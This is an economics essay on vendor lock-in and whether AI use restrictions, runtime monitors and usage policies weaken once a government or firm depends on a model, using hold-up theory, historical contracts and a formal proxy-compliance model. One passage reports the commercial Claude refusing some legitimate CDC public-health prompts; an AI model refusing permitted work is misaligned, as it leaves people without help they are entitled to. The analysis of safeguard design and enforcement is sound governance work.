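# Vendor lock-in and whether AI safeguards weaken once an institution depends on the model

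## Lock-in, hold-up and the kinds of safeguard a developer can set

Vendor lock-in occurs when changing supplier would cost a customer more than the change is worth. Economists have long studied it in markets such as banking, software and coal. It now matters for artificial intelligence because companies and government agencies are building their work around large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and because developers restrict how these models are used. A developer may, for example, forbid customers from using a model for mass surveillance. The question is whether such a restriction weakens once the customer depends on the model.

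A government agency might adopt a model on terms that forbid tracking people who are not under investigation, then spend two years writing instructions for the model, connecting it to case files and taking the whole system through a security review. Suppose the agency then asks the developer to drop the ban. Either side could easily have walked away on the day they signed, but if they parted now, the agency would have to redo two years of work and the developer would lose a customer for whom it may have made a special product. Would the developer keep the ban, and would it have decided differently on the first day?

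### Switching costs and hold-up

A switching cost is everything a customer loses or pays when it moves to another supplier, including retraining, retesting and lost work. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives everyday examples such as closing one bank account and opening another, learning a new software package, and giving up an airline's frequent-flyer rewards. In each case the customer has made an investment that works only with the current seller and would have to repeat it with the next. A family that could save $40 a year at another bank, but would spend a weekend redirecting its bills, is free to leave but usually stays, which makes it locked in.

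An outside option is what a party gets if the relationship ends. A worker who asks for a raise while holding another job offer has a good one. A Pentagon official described the lack of one to Fortune (2026), recalling when the leadership realized that it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Outside options matter after signing because most contracts are incomplete, which means they leave some future situations unsettled and the parties must bargain again when one arises. For example, a lease written before home-sharing websites existed may leave open whether the tenant can rent out the spare room by the night. Hold-up means using the other side's sunk investment in a relationship to extract better terms after the contract is signed. A builder holds up a household by tearing out the old kitchen and then asking for more money.

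*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains how investments that have no equally good use elsewhere can turn competition among many bidders into a relationship between a few parties, which persists when the contract comes up for renewal. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) works out how exposed such an investment leaves its owner. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) recounts how Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore later built the formal theory of who should have the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out.

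In the 1978 example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and it would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere, so once it is in place the owner does better to stay at any rent above $2,500. A second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for it on the same site. The first publisher can therefore go back on the deal and push the rent down almost to $3,500, which takes nearly $2,000 a day from the owner. With no second publisher, the amount at risk rises to $3,000 a day. The owner can also hold up the publisher by alleging breakdowns and asking for more, since a newspaper with no other press at hand loses heavily if printing stops.

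Hart's example concerns quality, which brings it closer to safeguards. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Nobody can list every impurity in advance, and ten years later ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract may allow the mine's owner to supply it, and the owner can charge the plant a high price for better coal because bringing it from another mine would be expensive.

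In the agency's case, too, both sides have made sunk investments. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret facility clearance and offers dedicated models for national security users. So it is not obvious which side dependence favours, and formal models give different results.

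### What makes a language model hard to leave

Most of the switching cost comes from embedding, which means building a model into an institution's systems, procedures and staff habits. Replacing the model itself may be easy. Palantir is an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into the system the customer uses, and a source close to it told Scientific American, "It's simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

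Prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, are often tuned to one model's quirks. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how a business search application ran into failures over successive versions of GPT, all from one supplier, OpenAI, until its developers built a set of tests for moving prompts between versions. By contrast, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, replaced the model in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month and found that the old prompt carried over "surprisingly well". Neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a clearly better one. However, their system answers questions from texts supplied with each question, which is a narrower job than many agencies want done.

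Tools and stored data tie a customer to a supplier more firmly. Each supplier has its own format for letting a model call other software, so a customer who switches needs adapters. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that memory services and document indexes on the supplier's servers are costly to export. Another obstacle, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), is the work of configuring coding agents and granting them permissions inside a firm's development process. Fine-tuning (extra training on the customer's own examples) has to be repeated on the new model, although the examples can be reused.

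An institution then has to test candidate models. Casey and colleagues first ruled out many models over bias, licensing, the location of data or hosting costs. They ran the remaining candidates on about 450 questions, and three assessors graded 146 answers by hand to check the automatic scoring. Military systems also need security approval. After the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, the head of one government contractor told reporters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). The same article describes how the removal disrupted staff habits. An IT contractor complained that operators had only just become comfortable with AI, and an official said that some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel.

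Lock-in is weaker when data, prompts, tools and tests are portable, meaning that a customer can move them to another supplier at low cost. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, makes this easier, although some parts of the connection remain specific to each supplier. Lock-in is also weaker because suppliers retire models quickly. Casey and colleagues had to replace theirs roughly every 12 months. A customer therefore pays for much of the retesting whether or not it changes supplier, and only the extra cost of moving to a different company counts towards lock-in.

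Many customers also keep a second supplier ready. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, collects surveys in which only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 81% of large companies used or were testing three or more families of models. Together, the figures fit customers who rarely leave but could, though the 11% alone would suggest strong lock-in. Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI published these surveys, as Costa points out, so the exact numbers call for some caution. The bank JPMorgan built its internal AI portal so that it could move between outside models, much as a power company might build a plant between several mines. Keeping several suppliers takes extra work, since each needs its own security review. Building software in-house with AI coding agents only partly frees a firm from suppliers. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, observes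 that the firm owns its code but still relies on outside AI infrastructure.

Where switching is easy, customers seem to switch. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many suppliers, closed models (those not available for download) handled about 80% of the traffic in mid-2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The two figures cover slightly different sets of models, but the drop is far too large for that difference to explain.

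The Pentagon was less locked in than its contractors had feared. About six months after the removal order, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of classified work had already moved to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and had strong reason to describe the move as smooth, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with a wait of 12 to 18 months for each system. The move may have been faster partly because the Pentagon controls much of its own approval process and can speed it up. Lock-in to a model can fall from severe to modest within six months, so any claim that dependence weakened a limit has to show how dependent the customer was on the date of the change.

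### Where a developer can set a limit

A developer can place a limit at four layers, and they differ mainly in who can change them after deployment.

The deepest safeguard is training the model to decline certain requests, which builds that behaviour into every copy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that a Claude model deployed on military networks is static, meaning that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it, so the developer cannot make the change without the customer's agreement. A customer that has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the skill to retrain them may be able to remove the refusals itself.

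Runtime safeguards are software around a deployed model, such as a classifier, that detects or blocks prohibited use. Whoever runs this software controls it. Anthropic can detect harmful activity on its commercial service as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

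A usage policy is a set of written rules on permitted use that a customer accepts by contract. A new version normally needs the customer's agreement, at least where the parties have negotiated their own terms. In the Pentagon's case, the firms that accepted Anthropic's policy were its platform partners, so an integrator stood between the developer and the user. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see directly how the military used the model. A breach could therefore go unnoticed unless somebody reported it.

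A developer can also restrict access to the model as a safeguard. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can suspend a customer's account the same day. Once the model runs on the customer's network, the developer can only refuse to supply the next model. That threat takes longer to have an effect, but it gives the developer some leverage when models become outdated within a year or so.

The developer can therefore lose control of two layers, runtime safeguards and access, when a model moves from its servers to the customer's, even if the usage policy doesn't change.

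### Whom a safeguard protects

A use restriction limits what the customer may do with the model, mainly to protect third parties. The ban on tracking, for example, protects residents but limits what the agency can do. A customer-protecting safeguard is a measure the customer itself wants, such as security, reliability or testing.

Dependence may push the two kinds of safeguard in opposite directions, because the customer wants fewer restrictions and more protection. If lock-in strengthens the developer, the developer can cut back on what the customer values, like the mine owner with the high-ash coal, perhaps by fixing security flaws slowly. It can also refuse to lift a restriction that the customer dislikes. If the customer is the stronger party, because it brings in much of the developer's revenue or has the powers of a state behind it, the developer lifts the restriction. The customer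 also insists on more testing, since a failure would now stop more of its work. A study that counted both kinds as "safety" might find no change on average even if each had changed a lot.

Some limits belong partly to both kinds. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare, in part because it judged the model too unreliable for the task, and a military customer has its own reasons to care about reliability.

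### Recognising erosion

Erosion means that a limit on the same customer becomes weaker between two dates, in what it forbids, who interprets it or who can enforce it. For example, the parties might narrow the agency's ban on tracking from all residents to citizens. They might keep the wording but let the agency's lawyers, rather than the developer's, decide what counts as tracking, which hands over the right that Hart's theory is about. Or the agency might move the model onto its own network, where the developer can neither see nor stop a breach. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for every legal purpose, whatever the developer's policy says. It weakens the limit in all three ways, because the law replaces the policy, the government's lawyers are the first to interpret the law, and the developer has no restriction of its own left to enforce.

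By January 2026, the usage policy for Anthropic's military work had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. That is a difference between two customers, so it does not by itself show that safeguards weakened for either one.

A limit can also weaken for reasons unrelated to dependence. Developers compete hard for customers before any lock-in exists because lock-in brings market power later, as Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*. They usually compete by offering low prices. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google licensed their products to US federal agencies for a dollar or less per agency. Loose terms can also attract customers. If a newcomer with no installed base offers the same concession as the incumbent, competition explains the concession better than hold-up does.

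A change of political will looks different because it affects every supplier at once. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language go into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order applied both to systems the military could not do without and to ones it had not yet bought.

Models also improve. A developer that forbids a task because its model is unreliable has good reason to lift the ban when the model becomes reliable. In that case, test results would probably support the change, and the developer would probably lift the ban for other customers too.

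Finally, the limit may have been a poor fit from the start. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for public health work. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the agency used its position to force this change, and Anthropic would have had at least as much reason to make it for a customer who could leave the next day. The change can still look like erosion, because the same customer ended up with a looser limit.

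## Two models of what dependence does to safeguards

Suppose the agency with the ban on tracking expects to use the model for three years. After paying the bill, the agency would get 100 a year in value from an unrestricted version of the model and 70 from the best rival, which comes without a ban. The ban reduces the model's value by 40 a year because it prevents the agency from doing some of its work. Changing supplier costs nothing before embedding and 50 afterwards. These numbers are made up to illustrate what the agency can credibly threaten before and after embedding.

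Three years of the unrestricted model would be worth 300 to the agency. The ban would reduce that value by 120, while moving to the rival on the first day would reduce it by only 90, so the agency would rather leave than accept the ban. If the same dispute arises after the model is embedded, with three years of use still ahead, leaving would reduce the value by 140 because the agency would also have to pay the switching cost. The agency would then rather accept the ban.

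| What the agency gets over three years | Before embedding | After embedding | After embedding, if the rival improves to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and accepts the ban | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Goes to the rival | 210 | 160 | 235 |

Once the model is embedded, the agency can still threaten to leave, but the developer has no reason to believe it. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) predicted that in bargaining of this kind, an outside option doesn't affect the deal unless somebody would actually take it. For example, a worker who is about to get $60,000 from one employer gains nothing by mentioning a $50,000 offer from another. The prediction did well in their laboratory experiment.

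The agency's threat to leave becomes credible again if the rival improves. If the rival is worth 95 a year, leaving costs 15 in lost value and 50 in switching, or 65 in total, compared with 120 for living with the ban. Any value above about 77 a year is enough. A longer horizon also helps the agency, even if the rival doesn't improve. Each extra year adds 40 to the cost of living with the ban but only 30 to the cost of using the rival, so an agency that plans more than five years ahead would switch.

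### Whether the developer gives way

An agency's threat to leave may fail even if it is credible. Suppose the developer earns 60 from the agency over the three years and values the ban at 150, perhaps because its staff would resign without it. The developer loses 60 if it keeps the ban and the agency leaves, but 150 if it lifts the ban. It will therefore let the agency go unless refusing also brings a further penalty above 90.

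Once the model is embedded, the developer no longer loses the 60 by refusing, because the agency stays. The penalty would then have to exceed 150 to make it comply, so lock-in makes the developer harder to pressure.

This assumes that the developer cares about what its own model does. A developer might care only about whether anyone tracks the residents. If the rival would do the same tracking, losing the agency as a customer would protect nobody, so the developer would give way whenever the agency could credibly threaten to leave. It would drop the ban on the first day, when that threat was credible, and keep it once lock-in meant the threat no longer was.

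### When the two sides can pay each other

So far nobody has offered any money. After embedding, the agency would pay up to 120 to have the ban lifted, but the developer wants at least 150 to lift it, so they can't agree on a price and the ban stays.

The ban also stays in place on the first day. The agency would get 210 from the rival and only 180 from the restricted model, so the developer has to cut its price by at least 30 over the three years, which it can afford out of the 60 it earns. After embedding, it can instead raise the price by up to 20 before the agency would do better to leave. The most the developer can charge therefore rises by 50, which is the switching cost, while the ban stays the same.

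Lock-in also doesn't change the outcome if the developer cares less about the ban. Suppose it values the ban at 100. The agency would then pay to remove the ban whether it negotiated before or after embedding the model. Before embedding, the price would be between 40 and 90. The developer would accept as little as 40 because it would lose 60 in earnings if the agency left, and the agency would pay no more than 90 because it could escape the ban by leaving at that cost. After embedding, the price would rise to between 100 and 120.

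Hart's account of renegotiation gives the general reason. If both sides can see what the contract left out and neither is short of money, they settle on whatever arrangement is worth most to the two of them together. Their bargaining positions then affect only how they divide the gains. The residents have no part in this bargain, so the ban protects them only to the extent that the developer values it.

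But payments aren't always possible. Hart gives the example of a manager who would like to pay an investor not to adopt a ruthless strategy but doesn't have the money. A developer that charges an agency one dollar can barely lower its price. An agency may have no authority to pay for the removal of a restriction, and a developer may not want people to see it selling one. In these cases the threats matter much more.

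### What could reverse the prediction

Simple hold-up theory therefore predicts that use restrictions become firmer when the customer is locked in, contrary to the worry that dependence weakens them. But the prediction assumes that the developer can do without the customer, the customer has no power beyond the contract, and rivals stay behind.

Suppose the agency brings in 200 over three years instead of 60. Losing it would now hurt the developer more than dropping the ban. On the first day, when the agency can credibly threaten to leave, the developer gives way unless the two can settle the matter with money. Once the model is embedded, the developer should be able to hold out, because the agency would be worse off leaving than staying. But the agency would be worse off by only 20, while the developer would lose 200. An angry official might accept that loss, especially if it made other suppliers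 more cooperative, so I would not expect many developers to risk losing 200 by holding out.

A government can also impose penalties unrelated to the contract. In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of Claude or face measures that included designation as a supply chain risk, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). In the numerical example, the developer gives way to any penalty above 150, however dependent the agency is.

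A rival that catches up makes the threat to leave credible again. The threat alone wouldn't change the developer's mind, since 60 is still less than 150, but it lowers the penalty needed from 150 to 90. The rival also limits what the developer can charge. With the rival at 95, the developer would have to give up 55 of its 60 to keep both the agency and the ban, and with the rival at 97, it would lose the agency.

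Real customers seem to tolerate a considerable price gap before they switch models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that shifting usage to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. Customers get some reliability for that money, so lock-in doesn't account for all of it. According to the paper, switching costs will probably slow the move to cheaper models but not prevent it.

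### Investing in customers and harvesting them later

The theory of switching costs also predicts that a supplier will treat customers well while it is trying to win them and less well once they are locked in, a pattern economists call "invest then harvest".

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, give the simplest version. Two identical firms compete for one customer over two years, and neither can commit in advance to a second-year price. If serving the customer costs either firm $100 a year and switching costs the customer $30, the firm that has the customer can charge just under $130 in the second year, because switching to the other firm would cost the customer at least $130. Both firms foresee this and compete for the extra $30, which brings the first-year price down to $70. The customer pays $200 in total, the same as it would without a switching cost.

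More detailed models complicate this result, but the low opening price remains. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer 1987) finds it in a market where the firms' products differ. In *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro 1988), new buyers keep arriving, and the firm that already has customers typically concentrates on them and leaves the new buyers to its rival. Similarly, an AI developer with many customers that already depend on it might keep its strict terms while a competitor wins new customers with looser ones.

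Farrell and Klemperer point out that a supplier can harvest by lowering quality instead of raising the price. Without the ban, the agency would put up with slow security fixes that cost it almost 90 on the first day, or almost 140 after embedding, before switching to the rival. If the two sides could write a contract for security work, the agency would pay for any work that was worth more to it than it cost the developer, but it is hard to prove to a court how carefully a company looked for flaws. *Optimal Contracts with Lock-In* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1989) shows that when a court can't verify quality and the buyer's set-up costs are unobservable, the buyer may stay with a supplier whose quality is too low. If the set-up costs are observable, the two sides can still reach the best outcome.

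For a use restriction, harvesting would be the opposite of erosion, because the developer would accept loose terms to win the customer and ask for tighter ones after lock-in. This should be easier in a contract negotiated with one agency than in a usage policy that covers everybody. Klemperer makes the same point about prices, arguing that a firm that has to charge old and new customers the same price must compromise between exploiting the old ones and attracting the new ones.

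A developer short of cash may also harvest sooner. Farrell and Klemperer describe research finding that US supermarket chains with the tightest finances raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. But when Klemperer reviewed the wider theory in 2005, he found little convincing field evidence that switching costs raise profits, although a few laboratory results suggested that they do.

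### Burnat and Davidson's model

Safeguards can also weaken because a locked-in customer stops checking them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this possibility with two players, a developer and a customer, called the vendor and the deployer. A regulator punishes harm according to fixed rules.

The developer moves first, choosing how auditable the system will be, *t*, and how much to spend on mitigation, *e*, which makes harm less likely. Auditability includes documentation and access for testing. The customer sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the system, and then chooses how closely to monitor it, *m*. If harm occurs, evidence of it emerges with probability *p*, which rises with auditability and monitoring. The regulator can act only on evidence.

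If the customer adopts the system, the developer's payoff is

B − c(t) − c(e) − λF × q × (p + Δ)

Here B is what the developer gains from the sale, and the next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty, λF, times the probability of harm, q, times the developer's exposure to detection. Independent auditors add Δ to that exposure without needing help from the customer or the developer.

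The customer's payoff is

V − I − c(m) − κ × q × (1 − p × δ/(1 + s))

The customer gets a system worth *V* and pays *I* for integration, plus the cost of monitoring. If harm occurs, it loses *κ*, but it can recover some of that loss if it has evidence, for instance by making the developer compensate it. The fraction it can recover is *δ*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the switching cost. If *δ* is 1, the customer recovers half its loss when *s* is 1 and a tenth when *s* is 9.

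Lock-in weakens safeguards by changing that fraction. A hospital that could easily change supplier has good reason to log a model's mistakes, because it can use the log to demand repairs or compensation. A hospital that can't leave gets less for the same effort, so it keeps a less complete log. Less evidence then reaches the regulator, so the developer expects smaller penalties and spends less on preventing mistakes.

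In the model, the developer's paperwork looks the same whether a customer is locked in or able to switch. Customers adopt any system that meets a minimum standard of auditability, and the developer never exceeds it because doing so would cost money and make penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the developer meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

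### Three settings and one solution

In the numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the developer does nothing, and mitigation reduces it one for one. The auditability minimum is 0.2, and most other quantities are 1.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
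| Portability only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The high lock-in result comes from two conditions that have to hold together. The customer monitors until a little more monitoring would cost as much as it recovers:

m = (0.6 − e) × 0.1 × exp(−0.2 − m)

The 0.1 is the tenth of its loss that the customer can recover. The developer mitigates until a little more mitigation would cost as much as it saves in penalties:

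e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m)

The division by 1 + m arises because the developer anticipates how the customer will respond. A safer system gives the customer less reason to monitor, which makes penalties less likely, so the developer has an extra reason to mitigate.

Trial and error solves the pair. With no monitoring, the developer would choose mitigation of 0.181, leaving a 0.419 chance of harm. Facing that risk, the customer would monitor at about 0.034. The developer would then raise mitigation to 0.235, and the customer would reduce monitoring to 0.029. After a few more rounds, monitoring settles at 0.030 and mitigation at 0.228. Expected harm is 0.6 minus 0.228, or 0.372.

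Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 reduces expected harm by about 27%. The same equations give expected harm of about 0.21 with no switching cost and about 0.42 with an infinite one. Lock-in can therefore double the harm in this example, but much harm remains without it, so Burnat and Davidson describe lock-in as an amplifier.

In the last setting, the audit alone eliminates harm. An audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough to do this at any switching cost, so an exposure of 1 would have worked even if the switching cost had stayed at 9. The customer stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find.

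Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives another reason why a developer might do too little. In Tsoy's model, one developer pays for safety training before it bargains with its customers over fees. Customers such as travel agencies bear the cost of a chatbot's bad advice and would gain from a safer chatbot, but the developer collects only part of that gain, so it may underinvest even without switching costs. Tsoy's customers can also train the chatbot further on their own data, which Burnat and Davidson's customer can't do.

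### How far the model reaches

Burnat and Davidson stress that their numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates from data. Their model is also static. The developer chooses mitigation once, before the customer integrates the system, and already knows how locked in the customer will be. The model compares customers with different switching costs, whereas erosion means that safeguards weaken for one customer over time. Applying the model to erosion requires assuming that the developer chooses again after integration, perhaps when it releases a new version. Burnat and Davidson note that repeated dealings could make the developer worry about its reputation or reduce compliance to a formality.

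The model includes only one vendor, so the switching cost has to represent the whole market. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar simplification but notes that software that routes requests between AI models may make customers less dependent on one provider over time.

A more serious problem is that embedding probably raises the customer's stake as well as its switching cost. A hospital that runs every ward on one model has more to lose from its mistakes than one that uses it for newsletters. In the equations, monitoring depends on the stake divided by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. Raising the switching cost from 1 to 9 makes the divisor five times larger, so a stake five times larger would cancel the effect of lock-in. The equations alone therefore can't show whether customers check more or less after embedding, and answering that requires evidence.

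The model also concerns harm that the customer wants to reduce, so it fits security flaws and wrong diagnoses much better than the ban on tracking, where the harm falls on residents and the agency wants to do the tracking. If the customer has no stake in the harm, the customer never monitors and the developer chooses mitigation of 0.18 at every switching cost, so lock-in has no effect. Even this version leaves out the conflict over a use restriction, because mitigation in the model never stops the customer from doing something it wants to do.

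The table sets out what each approach predicts when a customer becomes locked in.

| Approach | Use restriction | Customer-protecting safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with free payments | Lock-in changes the price and leaves the restriction alone | Survives if it is worth more than it costs, but the customer may pay more for it |
| Bargaining without payments | Firmer, unless the developer depends on the customer, faces a large penalty or has a rival that catches up | Weaker, because the customer tolerates a larger loss before leaving |
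| Invest then harvest | Loose at signing and tighter later | Good at signing and worse later, if quality is hard to verify |
| Burnat and Davidson | No effect if the customer has no stake in the harm | Weaker, through less monitoring and less mitigation, unless independent audits are strong or the customer's stake grows |

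## What happened to terms in earlier long-term contracts

Economists have tested hold-up theory mainly on car parts, coal and military equipment, where one side had often built something worth much less to anyone else. Most of the results concern prices or contract length. They help show which side gained power after signing, but a customer can pay more without the supplier's conduct changing. Findings about quality, delays and broken promises are rarer and bear more directly on safeguards.

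### General Motors and Fisher Body

In 1919, General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body, a Detroit company run by six brothers. Fisher had to build plants to serve this one customer, and the purchase commitment kept General Motors from demanding lower prices once they were built. General Motors also needed protection because it was giving up the right to switch suppliers. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6%, capped it at what other carmakers paid for similar bodies, and sent price disputes to arbitration. General Motors also bought 60% of Fisher's shares, but the brothers kept control for five years through a voting trust that required unanimous decisions.

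Klein and colleagues used the case in 1978 to illustrate hold-up. In their account, demand for closed cars rose sharply and Fisher took advantage of the contract. The price formula left out interest on capital, so when Fisher began producing more bodies per dollar of capital, General Motors thought it was overpaying. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. By 1924, General Motors found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it bought the rest of Fisher.

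In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) concluded, "There is no evidence that a holdup occurred." He found that the new body plants Fisher built from 1922 to 1925, in places such as Pontiac, St. Louis and Lansing, stood near General Motors plants. The story that Fisher had refused to build there came from testimony by Alfred Sloan, a president of General Motors, and Coase read it as describing a quarrel over who should pay for the plants. He also thought it absurd that the Fisher brothers would have harmed General Motors while holding some of its most senior posts, including three seats on its board by 1924.

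Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, rejected even the premise that Fisher's production technology was specific to General Motors. They found that the companies trusted each other, and attributed the merger to the need to coordinate production, secure the supply of bodies and use the Fisher brothers' executive talents.

Klein defended the hold-up account but changed it twice. Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepted that 12 of the 14 assembly plants Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924 were near General Motors facilities. He described the contract as working well in those years and dated the hold-up to 1925 and 1926, when Fisher wouldn't build a plant in Flint, Michigan. Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, argued instead that Fisher had held up General Motors by making it pay for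 half of the investment in new plants. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, dated that renegotiation to 1922, within the period he had earlier called successful.

In the revised account, Fisher gained because the price formula did not change. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fisher spends $100 million a year making bodies and has $100 million of its own capital in the plants. The 17.6% markup brings in $17.6 million, a return of 17.6% before overheads. If General Motors provides half the capital and the markup stays the same, Fisher earns 35.2% on its own $50 million.

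The hold-up theory deserves some suspicion because the date of the supposed hold-up keeps changing. General Motors' payments also have an innocent explanation, since Coase had learned from businessmen in the early 1930s that customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to their use. But both sides accepted that General Motors paid for some of the plants and that Fisher generally built them where General Motors wanted. If this was a hold-up, Fisher threatened to behave badly, received money and then behaved well. That fits the bargaining model with free payments, in which dependence changes the price but not the conduct.

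Conduct under the contract did suffer in 1925 and 1926. According to Klein, Fisher kept supplying Buick bodies from Detroit when a plant in Flint would have been more efficient. Klein says Fisher and General Motors couldn't agree on who would pay for the new plant because they were also negotiating the price of Fisher's remaining shares. Coase says the Fisher brothers were reluctant to build in Flint because the company had other customers it could supply more cheaply from Detroit.

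An AI developer with a locked-in customer might likewise threaten to slow its security fixes, accept a higher fee and then deliver the fixes on time. Anyone who examined only the fixes would miss the hold-up. The developer wouldn't have to deceive anybody. Klein points out that a hold-up requires only an event the contract doesn't cover and a reputation too weak to stop one side from exploiting that event.

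The exclusive clause has a closer parallel in government buying. An agency that promised one developer all its business for ten years would give up the option of buying elsewhere, as General Motors did.

Still, a single contract can't show how often hold-up happens, especially one that economists chose because it seemed to fit the theory. Coase's counterexample was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames. General Motors was its main customer and much of its equipment was specific to General Motors' cars, yet the two companies worked together well for decades without merging.

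### How companies prepare for dependence

In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) used a much larger sample of 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. For each contract, he measured the duration agreed at signing and the importance of the parties' relationship-specific investments. A utility with a power plant at the mouth of a mine, for example, has more to lose from a dispute than one whose plant can take coal by rail from several regions. The parties signed longer contracts when such investments mattered more.

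Joskow's result is good evidence that companies expect hold-up and try to prevent it. It doesn't show how well they succeed, because he studied the parties' initial commitments and not what they did later. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a utility that already had a long contract might feel safe building beside the mine.

*Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) used a change in the law to study cause and effect. The Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990 altered how US utilities bought coal, for reasons unrelated to any one contract. The law affected some groups of contracts differently from others, so Kacker compared how the groups changed over time. The results supported the theory that companies adjust their contracts according to how closely their investments tie them together.

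The coal findings concern the length of a commitment, so they provide little evidence about conduct. They suggest that an AI customer should negotiate protection before embedding a model, while it can still choose another supplier. A long commitment to one model would make little sense if the developer retires it within a year or so, but the two sides could agree to keep a use restriction for ten years, whichever model the customer was using.

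Even a long contract has gaps, and sometimes the parties leave them on purpose. *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (Crocker and Reynolds, 1993) examines this choice in US Air Force purchases of aircraft engines. Settling more questions in advance leaves less room for opportunism later, but it takes time and expertise. If an engine is still years from delivery and uses untried technology, lawyers might spend months on problems that never arise.

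Reynolds (1989) had examined such contracts in a doctoral thesis supervised by Crocker. He measured how tight a contract was by its type of price. A firm fixed price leaves little to argue about, while other types leave part of the price to be settled later. He related tightness to the time until performance, the uncertainty of the technology and the firm's reputation. The trade-off implies looser contracts when the future is hard to predict and tighter ones when the supplier has a reputation for exploiting gaps.

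Reynolds's measure is about price, but the same reasoning could apply to a use restriction. Neither a developer nor an agency can foresee everything a model will be able to do in three years, so both might prefer a short ban on "surveillance" to pages of definitions. Even a careful developer might therefore agree to a vague limit. But vagueness makes the right to interpret the limit more valuable, because more of the decisions come after signing.

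Overwork can also lead to looser contracts. *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* uses 150,000 contracts from 85 US procurement offices over 11 years to examine the effects of sudden increases in workload caused by retirements. Busier offices relied less on competition and on firm fixed prices, and their contracts cost more and carried a higher risk of renegotiation. An AI agreement that an overstretched office signs in a hurry may therefore be renegotiated for reasons unrelated to lock-in.

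### Infrastructure concessions

A concession gives a private company the right to run a road, port or water system, often for decades. The government keeps legal powers over the company but can't easily replace it, because the service has to continue. J. Luis Guasch examined what happened to such contracts in Latin America in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (World Bank, 2004).

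Guasch found that renegotiation was common, especially in water and transport, and often came within the first few years. Companies asked for it more often than governments did, and they frequently won higher tariffs and more time to make the investments they had promised.

Guasch's findings are closer to the worry about safeguards than anything in the coal or car industries, because they include delays in investment as well as higher tariffs. A delay is a change in conduct rather than price, and it can hurt people who never signed the contract, such as a family that has to wait longer for a water connection. The findings also show that promises made to win a contract can weaken soon afterwards, even when the other party is a government.

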